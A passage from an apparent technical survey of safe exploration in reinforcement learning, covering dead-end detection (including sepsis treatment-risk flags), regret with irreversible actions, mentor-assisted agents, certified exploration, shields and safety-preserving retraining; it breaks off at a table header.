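| Climb | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| Jump | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.063 |

Choosing actions uniformly at random leads to a dead end 47% of the time, compared with 21% for the secure random walk. The secure random walk can still select any action that may avoid a dead end, so the learner can discover that a risky action is the only way to a large reward. The patent application includes a proof that Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the original task, provided the learner keeps returning to every state that is not a dead end.

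The condition makes exploration more efficient but not safe. All values start at 0, so the learner treats every action as harmless until it has failed often enough to learn otherwise. The limits are also loose when risks are small. The limits for the three routes are 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, and the secure random walk takes each route about a third of the time.

If every action is very risky, no policy can meet the condition. For example, if there are two actions and each leads to a dead end 80% of the time, the condition limits the probability of choosing each one to 0.2, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The secure random walk then chooses each action half the time, which breaks both limits.

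In the bridge game from the patent application, any step off the bridge starts a fall of random length. The secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 runs. Three standard exploration methods may need millions of runs for bridges of length 11 to 15, and tens of millions for length 25. The game suits the method unusually well, because every wrong step is fatal and the learner can restart freely. Fatemi and colleagues also extended the method to neural networks and tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many fatal falls and few rewards.

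A learner may not need to discover every dead end by entering it. In *Dead-End Discovery and Secure Exploration via Large Language Models*, Polar, de Barros and colleagues use language models to find dead ends. A language model may identify a pit as inescapable from a description alone. It could also wrongly label a live state a dead end, which could rule out the only way to the goal, as with the detectors in the last section.

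### Warnings from intensive-care records

Doctors can't try treatments at random to find out which are fatal, but they have records of patients who died. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) adapted the security condition to such records in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They define a medical dead end as a state from which a patient will die whatever the treatment. They look for treatments to avoid because they consider the data too limited to identify the best ones.

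The records covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. They contained 44 measurements, which the researchers averaged over four-hour periods. There were 25 possible treatments, made up of five dose levels each of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two others estimated the value of each treatment in that state:

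- The death value has a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise. A value of −0.3 means that the patient has at least a 30% chance of dying, even with the best treatment from then on.
- The recovery value has a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.7 means that the patient has at most a 70% chance of recovering.

Every recorded stay ends in death or recovery, so the recovery value is always 1 plus the death value, and estimating one of them would be enough if the estimates were perfect. With two separately trained networks, each estimate can be used to check the other.

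The program rates a patient's state by the median value over all 25 treatments. In theory it should use the highest value, since one effective treatment is enough to rule out a dead end, but the highest estimate is also the most likely to be wrong. A state gets a red flag if its death value is at most −0.25 and its recovery value is at most 0.75, and a yellow flag if they are at most −0.15 and 0.85, respectively.

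These thresholds are far from −1 and 0, the values of a true dead end. Taken literally, the red threshold corresponds to a 75% chance of survival after a middling choice of treatment, if the later choices are good. Fatemi and colleagues set the thresholds by how well they separated survivors from patients who died. A red flag is better read as a warning of high risk, because Fatemi and colleagues caution that it does not identify a dead end in the mathematical sense.

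They tested the program on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used for training, 282 of whom died:

| Measure | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag up to 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Red flag for more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |
| Red flag throughout the last 24 hours | 5% | not given |
| Red flag throughout the last 8 hours | 13.9% | not given |

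Over 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

More than nine times as many patients survived as died, so a sizeable share of flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is small. If the percentages in the first row refer to all test patients, the program flagged about 8 people who later died and 5 who survived. Long-lasting flags are more reliable. By the same calculation, about 92 of the 105 patients who had a red flag for more than eight hours died. Still, two thirds of the patients who died never had such a flag.

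### Earlier warnings

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the average outcome is too optimistic a basis for warnings. Their networks estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, and the program applies its thresholds to the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. Training also includes a penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the records.

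They used a newer database with hourly data on 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died. The new program raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method. Earlier flags alone don't show that the program is better, since a more sensitive alarm goes off earlier for everyone, and the first flags also came earlier for survivors.

A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve, which takes all possible thresholds into account. It is roughly the probability that a random patient who died has a higher risk score than a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. The results were:

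| Estimates | Without the training penalty | With the training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Distribution of outcomes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone accounts for most of the improvement. Looking at the worst outcomes also probably doesn't help for the stated reason. With exact values, every run scores −1 for death or 0 for survival. If a patient has a 4% chance of dying, the average of the worst tenth is −0.4, and if the chance is 10% or more, it is −1. A higher risk never gives a better score, so ranking patients by this average can't be more accurate than ranking them by risk. The gain probably comes from smaller errors in the networks' estimates.

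### What the records cannot show

A dead end is a state where no treatment works, but medical records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors chose. Suppose 100 patients reached a certain state, all received treatment A or B, and all died. These records are equally consistent with a dead end and with a state in which treatment C, which nobody tried, would have saved everyone. More records of patients who received only A or B would not distinguish the two.

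Neural networks fill such gaps by extrapolating from similar patients and treatments. The training penalty that Killian and colleagues use makes untried treatments look worse than they would from the data alone. This is sensible when recommending treatments, because it avoids recommending one without evidence. But it makes the search for dead ends less cautious, because a state looks more hopeless when nobody has tried the alternatives.

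The treatments that doctors did try are also hard to judge. Doctors give high doses of vasopressors mainly to very sick patients, so high doses are associated with high mortality even if they help. Fatemi and colleagues compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, and found that the two groups had similar values and clinical scores until the first flag. They take this as evidence against an inherent difference between the groups, and suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the deaths. But the groups may have differed in ways that the doctors could see but the 44 measurements don't capture. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

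Some deaths in the 2021 data also followed a decision to stop treatment, and the record may end when staff disconnect life support or when the patient asks for treatment to stop. Fatemi and colleagues take clinical notes that discuss a move to comfort care as confirmation that dead ends exist, but these notes show that doctors considered the patient beyond help. If doctors always stop treatment at that point, the patient will die whether or not they were right, and a program trained on the records will learn that such patients cannot be saved.

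Both papers use databases from the same Boston hospital, and neither tests its method elsewhere. Killian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were starting to apply their method with clinicians, but that nobody had yet validated it thoroughly enough for use on patients. Records from other hospitals could show whether the flags predict death there too. Doctors would have to try a different treatment, ideally in a controlled trial, to find out whether it would save flagged patients. Both papers warn against using the flags alone to deny anyone treatment. Giving up on flagged patients would also make the flags look more accurate than they are.

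## Exploring when a single failure cannot be undone

The learners in the last section could get stuck thousands of times, because a simulator or a person reset them to the start. A robot learning on Mars has nobody to reset it. Suppose each untried action has a 1% chance of destroying it. If it tries 100 such actions, it survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving all 100, the risk of each would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

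The robot can't measure such risks by trial and error. As with the lobby buttons, ruling out a 1% risk takes 299 trials, and a robot that did face that risk would have only a 5% chance of surviving them all. The security condition from the last section does not help either, because the learner estimates the condition's limits from its own failures. The robot needs another source of information about danger, such as a map, a known way home or somebody to ask.

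### Why regret guarantees assume that mistakes are reversible

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the learner earned while learning. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. If the regret is √T, for example, the average loss is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.001 after a million.

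Such guarantees usually assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. For UCRL, a standard algorithm, the bound on regret after T steps is roughly proportional to √T times the model's diameter. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair where this takes longest. If some state is unreachable from another, the diameter is infinite and the bound is useless.

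Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, show that the algorithm itself fails in this case, not just the proof. UCRL is optimistic, so it assumes that a state it has never visited offers the highest possible reward. If the state is unreachable, no data can correct that assumption, so UCRL keeps trying to reach it and its regret grows in proportion to T. This happened in a simulated taxi problem in which 100 of the 500 listed states were impossible to reach. Their own algorithm, TUCRL, tries an action often enough and then ignores any transition that the action has never produced, though it reconsiders the transition from time to time. Its regret grows roughly as √T.

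TUCRL can handle states that the learner can't reach, but it assumes that the learner can return to the start from every state it may enter. The dead end in the three-route example violates this assumption.

With dead ends, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without further information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low one, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a learner that picks the wrong action has a regret of T − 1 over T steps. A learner that picks at random has half that regret on average.

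Many researchers avoid the problem by resetting the learner periodically. Others compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because no policy could do better from there.

### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even the second, more lenient standard is dangerous. In the paper, an agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current situation, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments are more general than finite MDPs because the agent may see only part of what is going on, the rules may change over time, and the same situation may never recur.

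The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that later rewards count for less, and that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the value of receiving the maximum reward forever ("No Heaven"). Under these assumptions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would cause the event within a set number of steps with probability at least ε > 0.

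If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing a great many other abilities.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some course of action n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical except that try n + 1 leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it can't distinguish the two environments and behaves the same in both. In the second one it keeps passing up the chance of maximum reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the definition.

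By the same arithmetic as at the beginning of this section, if a course of action is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving k separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero as k grows.

The theorem doesn't give a time limit, so the agent may last for centuries. Incapacitation can also be harmless. A chess program has no move that would destroy it, so it counts as incapacitated even though it has lost nothing. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't apply to every learner. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises its expected reward given its prior beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. It then fails to be asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. Their result is therefore an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous environments.

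### Exploring only where the agent can return

A skier who doesn't know the area can still avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this idea into a constraint on policies. The agent must start with a belief, a probability distribution over the models that might be true. The designer sets a safety level δ, and a policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its home state with probability at least δ. This property is called returnability.

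The agent has to know how to get back. If one of two paths leads home and the other is a trap, a way back certainly exists, but an agent that can't tell them apart may still not get home.

Averaging over the possible models can also be misleading. Suppose a robot has gone through a gate that either always opens from the far side or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the gate with probability 1/2, so a robot that keeps pushing seems certain to get home, when its true chance is 1/2.

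Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They use the average model but subtract a correction at each step that grows with the uncertainty about the outcome. The resulting estimate of the probability of getting home is never higher than the true value, so every policy that passes is δ-safe. The planner first computes the best way back from every state, then finds the exploration policy that is expected to yield the most information within the safety limit. The stricter condition also rejects some policies that are safe enough. In one small grid, the estimated risk of getting stuck was twice the true value.

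They tested the method on a simulated rover that explored an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones. Information is measured here by how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map:

| Safety level δ | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
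| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much. A planner that used the average model without the correction did as badly as the unconstrained one. Among the safe explorers, though, more caution meant less learning. The rover with a δ of 0.98 learned about a fifth as much as the one with a δ of 0.70, and a rover with a δ of 1 could not explore safely at all. These results come from a single map, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

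The safety level also applies to each plan separately, and the agent makes a new plan after every step. If each of 100 successive plans carried the full 2% risk that a δ of 0.98 allows, the rover would survive with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

### Growing a set of certified states

Danger often changes gradually from place to place, so an agent can learn about one state by taking measurements nearby. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) use this in the SafeMDP algorithm, described in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Each state has an unknown safety value, and states with values below a threshold are failure states. The agent must know where each action leads, a few states that are safe to start from, and how quickly the safety value can change with distance. As it explores, it measures safety values and uses a statistical model to compute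 a confidence interval for the value of every state it has not yet visited.

The agent enters only states that it has certified. To certify a new state, it checks three conditions:

1. The value is high enough. If a certified state has a value of at least l, and values change by at most L per unit of distance, a state at distance d has a value of at least l − L × d. This must not be below the threshold.
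2. The agent can reach the state in one step from a certified state.
3. The agent can get back to the certified states by passing only through states that meet condition 1.

Take a robot on a grid of six squares:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | A | B | C |
| **South** | D | E | F |

The threshold is 0, and values change by at most 1 per move. The robot has certified A and B, and knows that both have a value of at least 1.5. It can move between neighbouring squares in either direction, except that E is a hollow that it can leave only towards F. It now checks the other four squares:

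| Square | Lowest possible value | Reachable in one step? | Way back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | Yes | To B | Certified |
| D | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | Yes | To A | Certified |
| E | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | Yes | Only through F | Not yet |
| F | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | No | Through C | Not yet |

The robot goes to C and finds that C's value is at least 1.2. The value of F is therefore at least 0.2, so F meets condition 1. The robot can reach F from C and return the same way, so it certifies F. The hollow now has a safe way out, and the robot certifies E in the same round. Without condition 3, the robot might have dropped into E at the start, when the only exit could have been a failure state.

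SafeMDP always measures the most uncertain of the states where a good result could help certify others as safe. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters a failure state. With the same probability, it certifies every state the procedure could certify, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

The test of SafeMDP used a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, where a rover failed if it tried to climb a slope of more than 30°. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without a failure. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Another version, which did not account for the slopes, drove over the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe climb.

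This success is weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems, because the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires and tuned the smoothness settings until the rover was both safe and able to explore well. An operator who doesn't know the terrain cannot tune them this way, and a crevasse that the settings don't allow for would invalidate the guarantee. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) makes the search more efficient but in the worst case certifies the same states.

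*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy that is known to be safe but may perform poorly. The agent explores with a learned model and switches to the safe policy when necessary, using a pessimistic estimate of how well that policy will do. This method suits a designer who has a cautious controller but no model of the environment. The paper proves a bound on regret, but it measures regret per episode, so the bound applies to an agent that starts afresh after each one.

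### Learning the way back from experience

If the designer has neither a map nor a safe policy, the agent can try to learn which actions are reversible. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) proposed a method in which the agent learns two policies together, one for the task and one for returning to the start. The designer has to define what counts as returning, and someone must be available to rescue the agent when it fails to return.

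The reset policy has its own value estimates, which predict how well the agent could get back after each possible action. The agent checks this estimate before it takes a task action, and if the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. A robot near the edge of a table might estimate its chance of getting back at 0.95 after a step sideways and 0.4 after a step forwards. With a threshold of 0.8, it could step sideways, but it would turn back instead of stepping forwards.

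In tests, this greatly reduced how often a person had to reset the agent. Some resets were still needed because the estimates are unreliable until the agent has had some failures to learn from. For example, a robot that has never fallen off a table has no data on how a fall affects its chance of returning.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, accept that some failures will happen. Their agent learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states, and it calls for help when it enters one, for example after a robot arm pushes an object off the table, so people don't have to watch the whole training. In simulated control tasks, the agent needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. The method still needs someone who can undo the damage.

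In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from recorded runs. They train a classifier to predict which of two moments in a run came first. If a robot wanders between the hall and the kitchen, either may come first, so the classifier can do no better than chance. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, so the classifier can learn to get the order right every time, which suggests that breaking the vase is irreversible. The agent can then avoid such actions or explore them less.

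The method needs no reward and no prior knowledge of the environment, but the recorded runs must include the irreversible events. It can also mistake a reversible action for an irreversible one if the recordings never show it being reversed. For example, if a robot always went from its dock to the kitchen and the recording stopped there, the trip would look irreversible. Avoiding all irreversible actions would also rule out many desirable ones, such as a courier handing over a parcel. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the method has theoretical support but no formal guarantee on regret.

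### Asking a mentor

An agent can also avoid fatal experiments by asking someone more knowledgeable. Cohen and colleagues follow their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee starts with beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

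An approximate version of Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall, because it may still enter a trap by mistake when it acts on its own.

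In 2024, Plaut and colleagues asked how often an agent has to consult a mentor to avoid a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. They define regret as the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's earlier answers to new situations. The researchers assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using an answer from a situation at distance d adds at most L × d to the risk of catastrophe.

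This assumption is not enough by itself. If the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero as T grows, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is never at risk. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses there, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

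The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then follows three rules:

1. Learn to imitate the mentor, and use the learned policy to propose an action.
2. If no earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action is close enough to the current one, ask, and do what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise take the proposed action. Ask a question at random now and then to improve the imitation.

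Imitation limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. If n quantities describe a situation, the regret after T steps is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward as well, in MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They split the agent's regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in those states. If the agent's mistakes hardly change what happens next, it stays in much the same states as the mentor, so both losses are small.

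Their bounds on the regret and on the number of questions are both proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again apart from logarithmic factors. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient under these conditions. It is the strongest of the recent guarantees for problems with dead ends, since it needs neither resets nor a model. But the agent needs very many questions when n is large. Without the constants, the formula gives these shares of steps with a question after a million steps:

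| Quantities describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With n = 10, the share would not fall to 1% until step 10⁴⁴. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that collecting examples in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, but detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an unsolved problem. The mentor must be available and answer in time, which a driver may be unable to do when a car is already skidding. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.

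*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) uses no mentor and instead lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks too risky. A single bad action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The paper proves that regret grows more slowly than T if the situations always come from the same distribution. Because the problem is a bandit, actions don't affect which situation comes next, so the result covers irreparable losses but not states that the agent can't leave. It also helps only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for a drone in mid-air.

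### Safe shortcuts that nobody tries

Caution can also lead an agent to incur unnecessary costs that its records don't reveal. Suppose a robot always uses a corridor that costs 4 per trip and never tries a shortcut that would cost 1. After 10,000 trips, the robot has incurred 30,000 in unnecessary cost if the shortcut is safe, but its records are the same as they would be if the shortcut were deadly.

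Whether to try the shortcut depends on the penalty for failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shortcut destroys the robot on its first use and a 99% chance that it is always safe. If the penalty for losing the robot is 10,000, the expected loss from one trial is 100. The expected saving is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 per trip, so the trial is worthwhile if the robot has at least 34 trips ahead of it. If the chance of destruction is 50%, the robot needs more than 3,300 trips. The decision therefore depends heavily on the chance of destruction, and the robot has no data about it.

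An agent that weighs such risks correctly can still miss a permanent improvement. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns nothing until some unknown time, and 1 per step after that. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never earn anything. Trying it is worthwhile at first, because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that it will ever earn anything falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts earning 1 at step 101, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

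The other remedies have similar limitations. SafeMDP never visits a safe plateau if the only way there crosses a strip that it can't certify as safe. Missing the plateau doesn't violate its guarantee of complete exploration, because the guarantee covers only what it can certify from the starting states.

An agent that learns from a mentor can have zero regret relative to the mentor even if it never takes a shortcut that the mentor avoids. Plaut and colleagues mention an exception that Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 for models with finitely many states. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy, even if the mentor does not. For this result to cover the shortcut, the mentor must know it is safe and sometimes take it.

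It may also be possible to test the shortcut with a smaller expected loss. If an old robot worth only 100 tries it first, the expected loss is 1, and the expected saving on a single later trip is at least that large.

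## Checking and running autonomous agents

Someone who has to approve an agent usually receives a trained policy, often a neural network, without any proof that it is safe. If they have a model of what each action can do, they can take four steps:

1. List the failure states as well as the goal.
2. Find the decisions that take the policy from a safe state to an unsafe one.
3. Block such decisions while the agent runs.
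4. Protect these results when the policy changes, and test it on new tasks.

Nobody has a complete model of this kind for a language model that edits software or plans for a household robot, so the evidence about those agents comes mainly from tests.

### Listing what must not happen

If a robot's policy is optimized only for reaching the kitchen, the robot may break a vase on the way, so whoever approves the policy needs a separate list of harms to check it against.

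Many actions are harmful only in certain situations. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of a robot that has to put down a knife. Leaving it on the table is dangerous if a child is near the table and harmless otherwise. They attach a condition to each dangerous action and keep a counter that rises whenever the robot takes the action while the condition holds. A designer can require the counter to stay at zero, or can tolerate a few minor incidents.

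The state must include every fact that these conditions depend on. This is easier for physical harm, since sensors can detect a collision or a spill, than for disruptions such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service.

The approver also has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Any unavoidable risk of failure makes a state count as unsafe, so if the model includes a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall at every step, every state counts as unsafe. Leaving out such outcomes is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the modeller should record it. If the remaining risks are too large to leave out, the approver needs to limit the probability of failure instead of requiring it to be zero.

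### Finding the decision at fault

Suppose a robot has to get from its dock to the kitchen without breaking a vase:

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay | dock |
| Dock | leave | hall |
| Hall | cut across | kitchen, wet floor |
| Hall | go round | kitchen |
| Wet floor | turn | hall, slide |
| Wet floor | go on | kitchen, slide |
| Slide | brake | kitchen, broken vase |
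| Slide | steer | wet floor, broken vase |

In a test, a robot following the trained policy leaves its dock, cuts across the hall, drives onto a wet floor, turns, starts to slide, brakes and breaks a vase. Braking was the last decision, but steering instead could have broken the vase too. To find the mistake, the tester has to know which states were already unsafe.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, describe a procedure called Prop-U that works backwards from the failures:

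1. Mark every failure state.
2. Reject every action that may lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state in which all actions are rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The broken vase rules out "brake" and "steer", so the procedure marks the slide as unsafe. Marking the slide rules out "turn" and "go on", so the procedure marks the wet floor too. That rules out "cut across", but "go round" is still available in the hall, so the procedure stops. The slide and the wet floor are unsafe but not dead ends, because the robot may still reach the kitchen from both.

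A fault is a decision in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, look for faults by working backwards through a failed run. Suppose a robot leaves its dock, cuts across a hall, then brakes and turns but still has an accident. Braking and turning are not faults if the robot was already in an unsafe state. Cutting across the hall is a fault if the robot was safe until then and the decision put it at risk. Leaving the dock is not a fault, because it led only to the hall, where the robot could still have avoided any risk. If every state before the accident was unsafe, the run contains no fault.

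A reasonably good policy rarely fails in random tests, so the tester also needs a way to search for unsafe runs. Jain and colleagues simulate the policy, look a few steps ahead and favour the outcomes that seem closest to a failure. This method found many more unsafe runs than random sampling. But a search that finds no unsafe run proves the policy safe only if it has covered everything that could happen.

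The method can also check whether a few changes would repair the policy. In the example, one change is enough, since the robot can go around instead of cutting across.

### Checking safety in large models

Prop-U takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, but a short description can imply an enormous number of failure states. On Schmalz and Jain's benchmarks, it ran out of memory while listing them. The alternative is to start from the state in question and look for one safe policy. They compare two algorithms that do this with Prop-U:

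| Algorithm | Work in the best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | Every failure state | Linear in the number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | Only the states that a smallest safe policy may visit | Exponential in the size of the model |
| iPI | Only the states that a smallest safe policy may visit | Polynomial in the size of the model |

TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows one possible policy as deeply as it can and backs up when it reaches a failure. However, it may explore the same states again along every path that leads to them. Schmalz and Jain construct a model with 2d + 2 states and 2^d paths. With d = 30, the model has 62 states but more than a billion paths.

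The iPI algorithm starts with a preferred action in each state and looks for unsafe states that the resulting policy may reach. It then replaces the decisions that lead there and repeats the search. Each unsuccessful round identifies at least one more unsafe state, so there can't be more rounds than states.

The tests used states that small neural-network policies had visited. The problems included stacking blocks, transporting packages and balancing a pendulum, with up to 80 whole-number variables. iPI decided almost all cases within a second, and TarjanSafe was about as fast on most problems. The exception was a new problem based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly past obstacles forever. On this problem, iPI was exponentially faster than TarjanSafe at confirming that a state was safe, but the two were equally fast at detecting unsafe states.

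### Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the action may lead to an unsafe state, the shield replaces it with one that can't. In the example, it blocks "cut across" and sends the robot round.

The shield has to use the whole unsafe region. If it blocked only actions that can break the vase at the next step, it would let the robot onto the wet floor. Once the robot was sliding, the shield would have to block both remaining actions. A shield that uses the whole region avoids this as long as the model is correct, because every safe state has at least one action whose outcomes are all safe. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore always has a permitted action.

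This guarantee requires a list of the failure states, every possible outcome of each action and a reliable reading of the current state, but not the probabilities of the outcomes. If the model has too many states to list, an agent could check the possible next states with an algorithm such as iPI. A check that takes a second might be fast enough for a courier robot, but not for a skidding car.

If the model omits a possible outcome, the shield may permit a dangerous action. If a robot takes 1,000 permitted actions a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure the modeller overlooked, the chance of at least one such failure per day is about 10%.

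If the model includes an outcome that can't happen, the shield may block actions that the agent needs. For example, if the model wrongly listed the wet floor as an outcome of "go round", the hall would count as unsafe, and the shield would keep the robot at its dock forever, making the dock a dead end. Even a shield with a correct model does not ensure success, since a policy of never leaving the dock passes every check.

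The agent may also end up in an unsafe state despite the shield, perhaps because somebody has just spilled water around it. No action then passes the check, so the designer needs a fallback. Taking the action with the lowest failure probability is sensible, but it requires knowing or estimating those probabilities.

### Retraining without losing safety

Retraining an agent for a new task can change decisions that were previously safe. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield can hide this loss of safety, because it corrects the policy's actions without making the policy itself safe. An operator can watch for this by counting how often the shield intervenes.

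SafeAdapt keeps a policy safe on an old task by limiting how training on a new one can change it. The policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. SafeAdapt starts from a safe policy and computes a range for each weight, so that every combination of weights within these ranges gives a policy that is safe on the old task. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

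SafeAdapt certifies the ranges using the probabilities that the network assigns to actions, although the agent just takes the most probable action. If a state has M safe actions, SafeAdapt requires their total probability to exceed M/(M + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe.

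Below this threshold, the agent can still act unsafely even when the total probability of the safe actions is high. Suppose there are two safe actions and one unsafe one, so the threshold is 2/3. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for the unsafe one, the agent acts safely because its most probable action is safe. If training changes these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total for the safe actions rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent now takes the unsafe action.

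Anisimov and colleagues trained policies on one Frozen Lake map and retrained them on another with holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights but does not forbid them. The averages over ten repetitions were:

| Retraining method | Safe decisions next to holes, old map | Safe runs, old map | Success, new map |
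|---|---|---|---|
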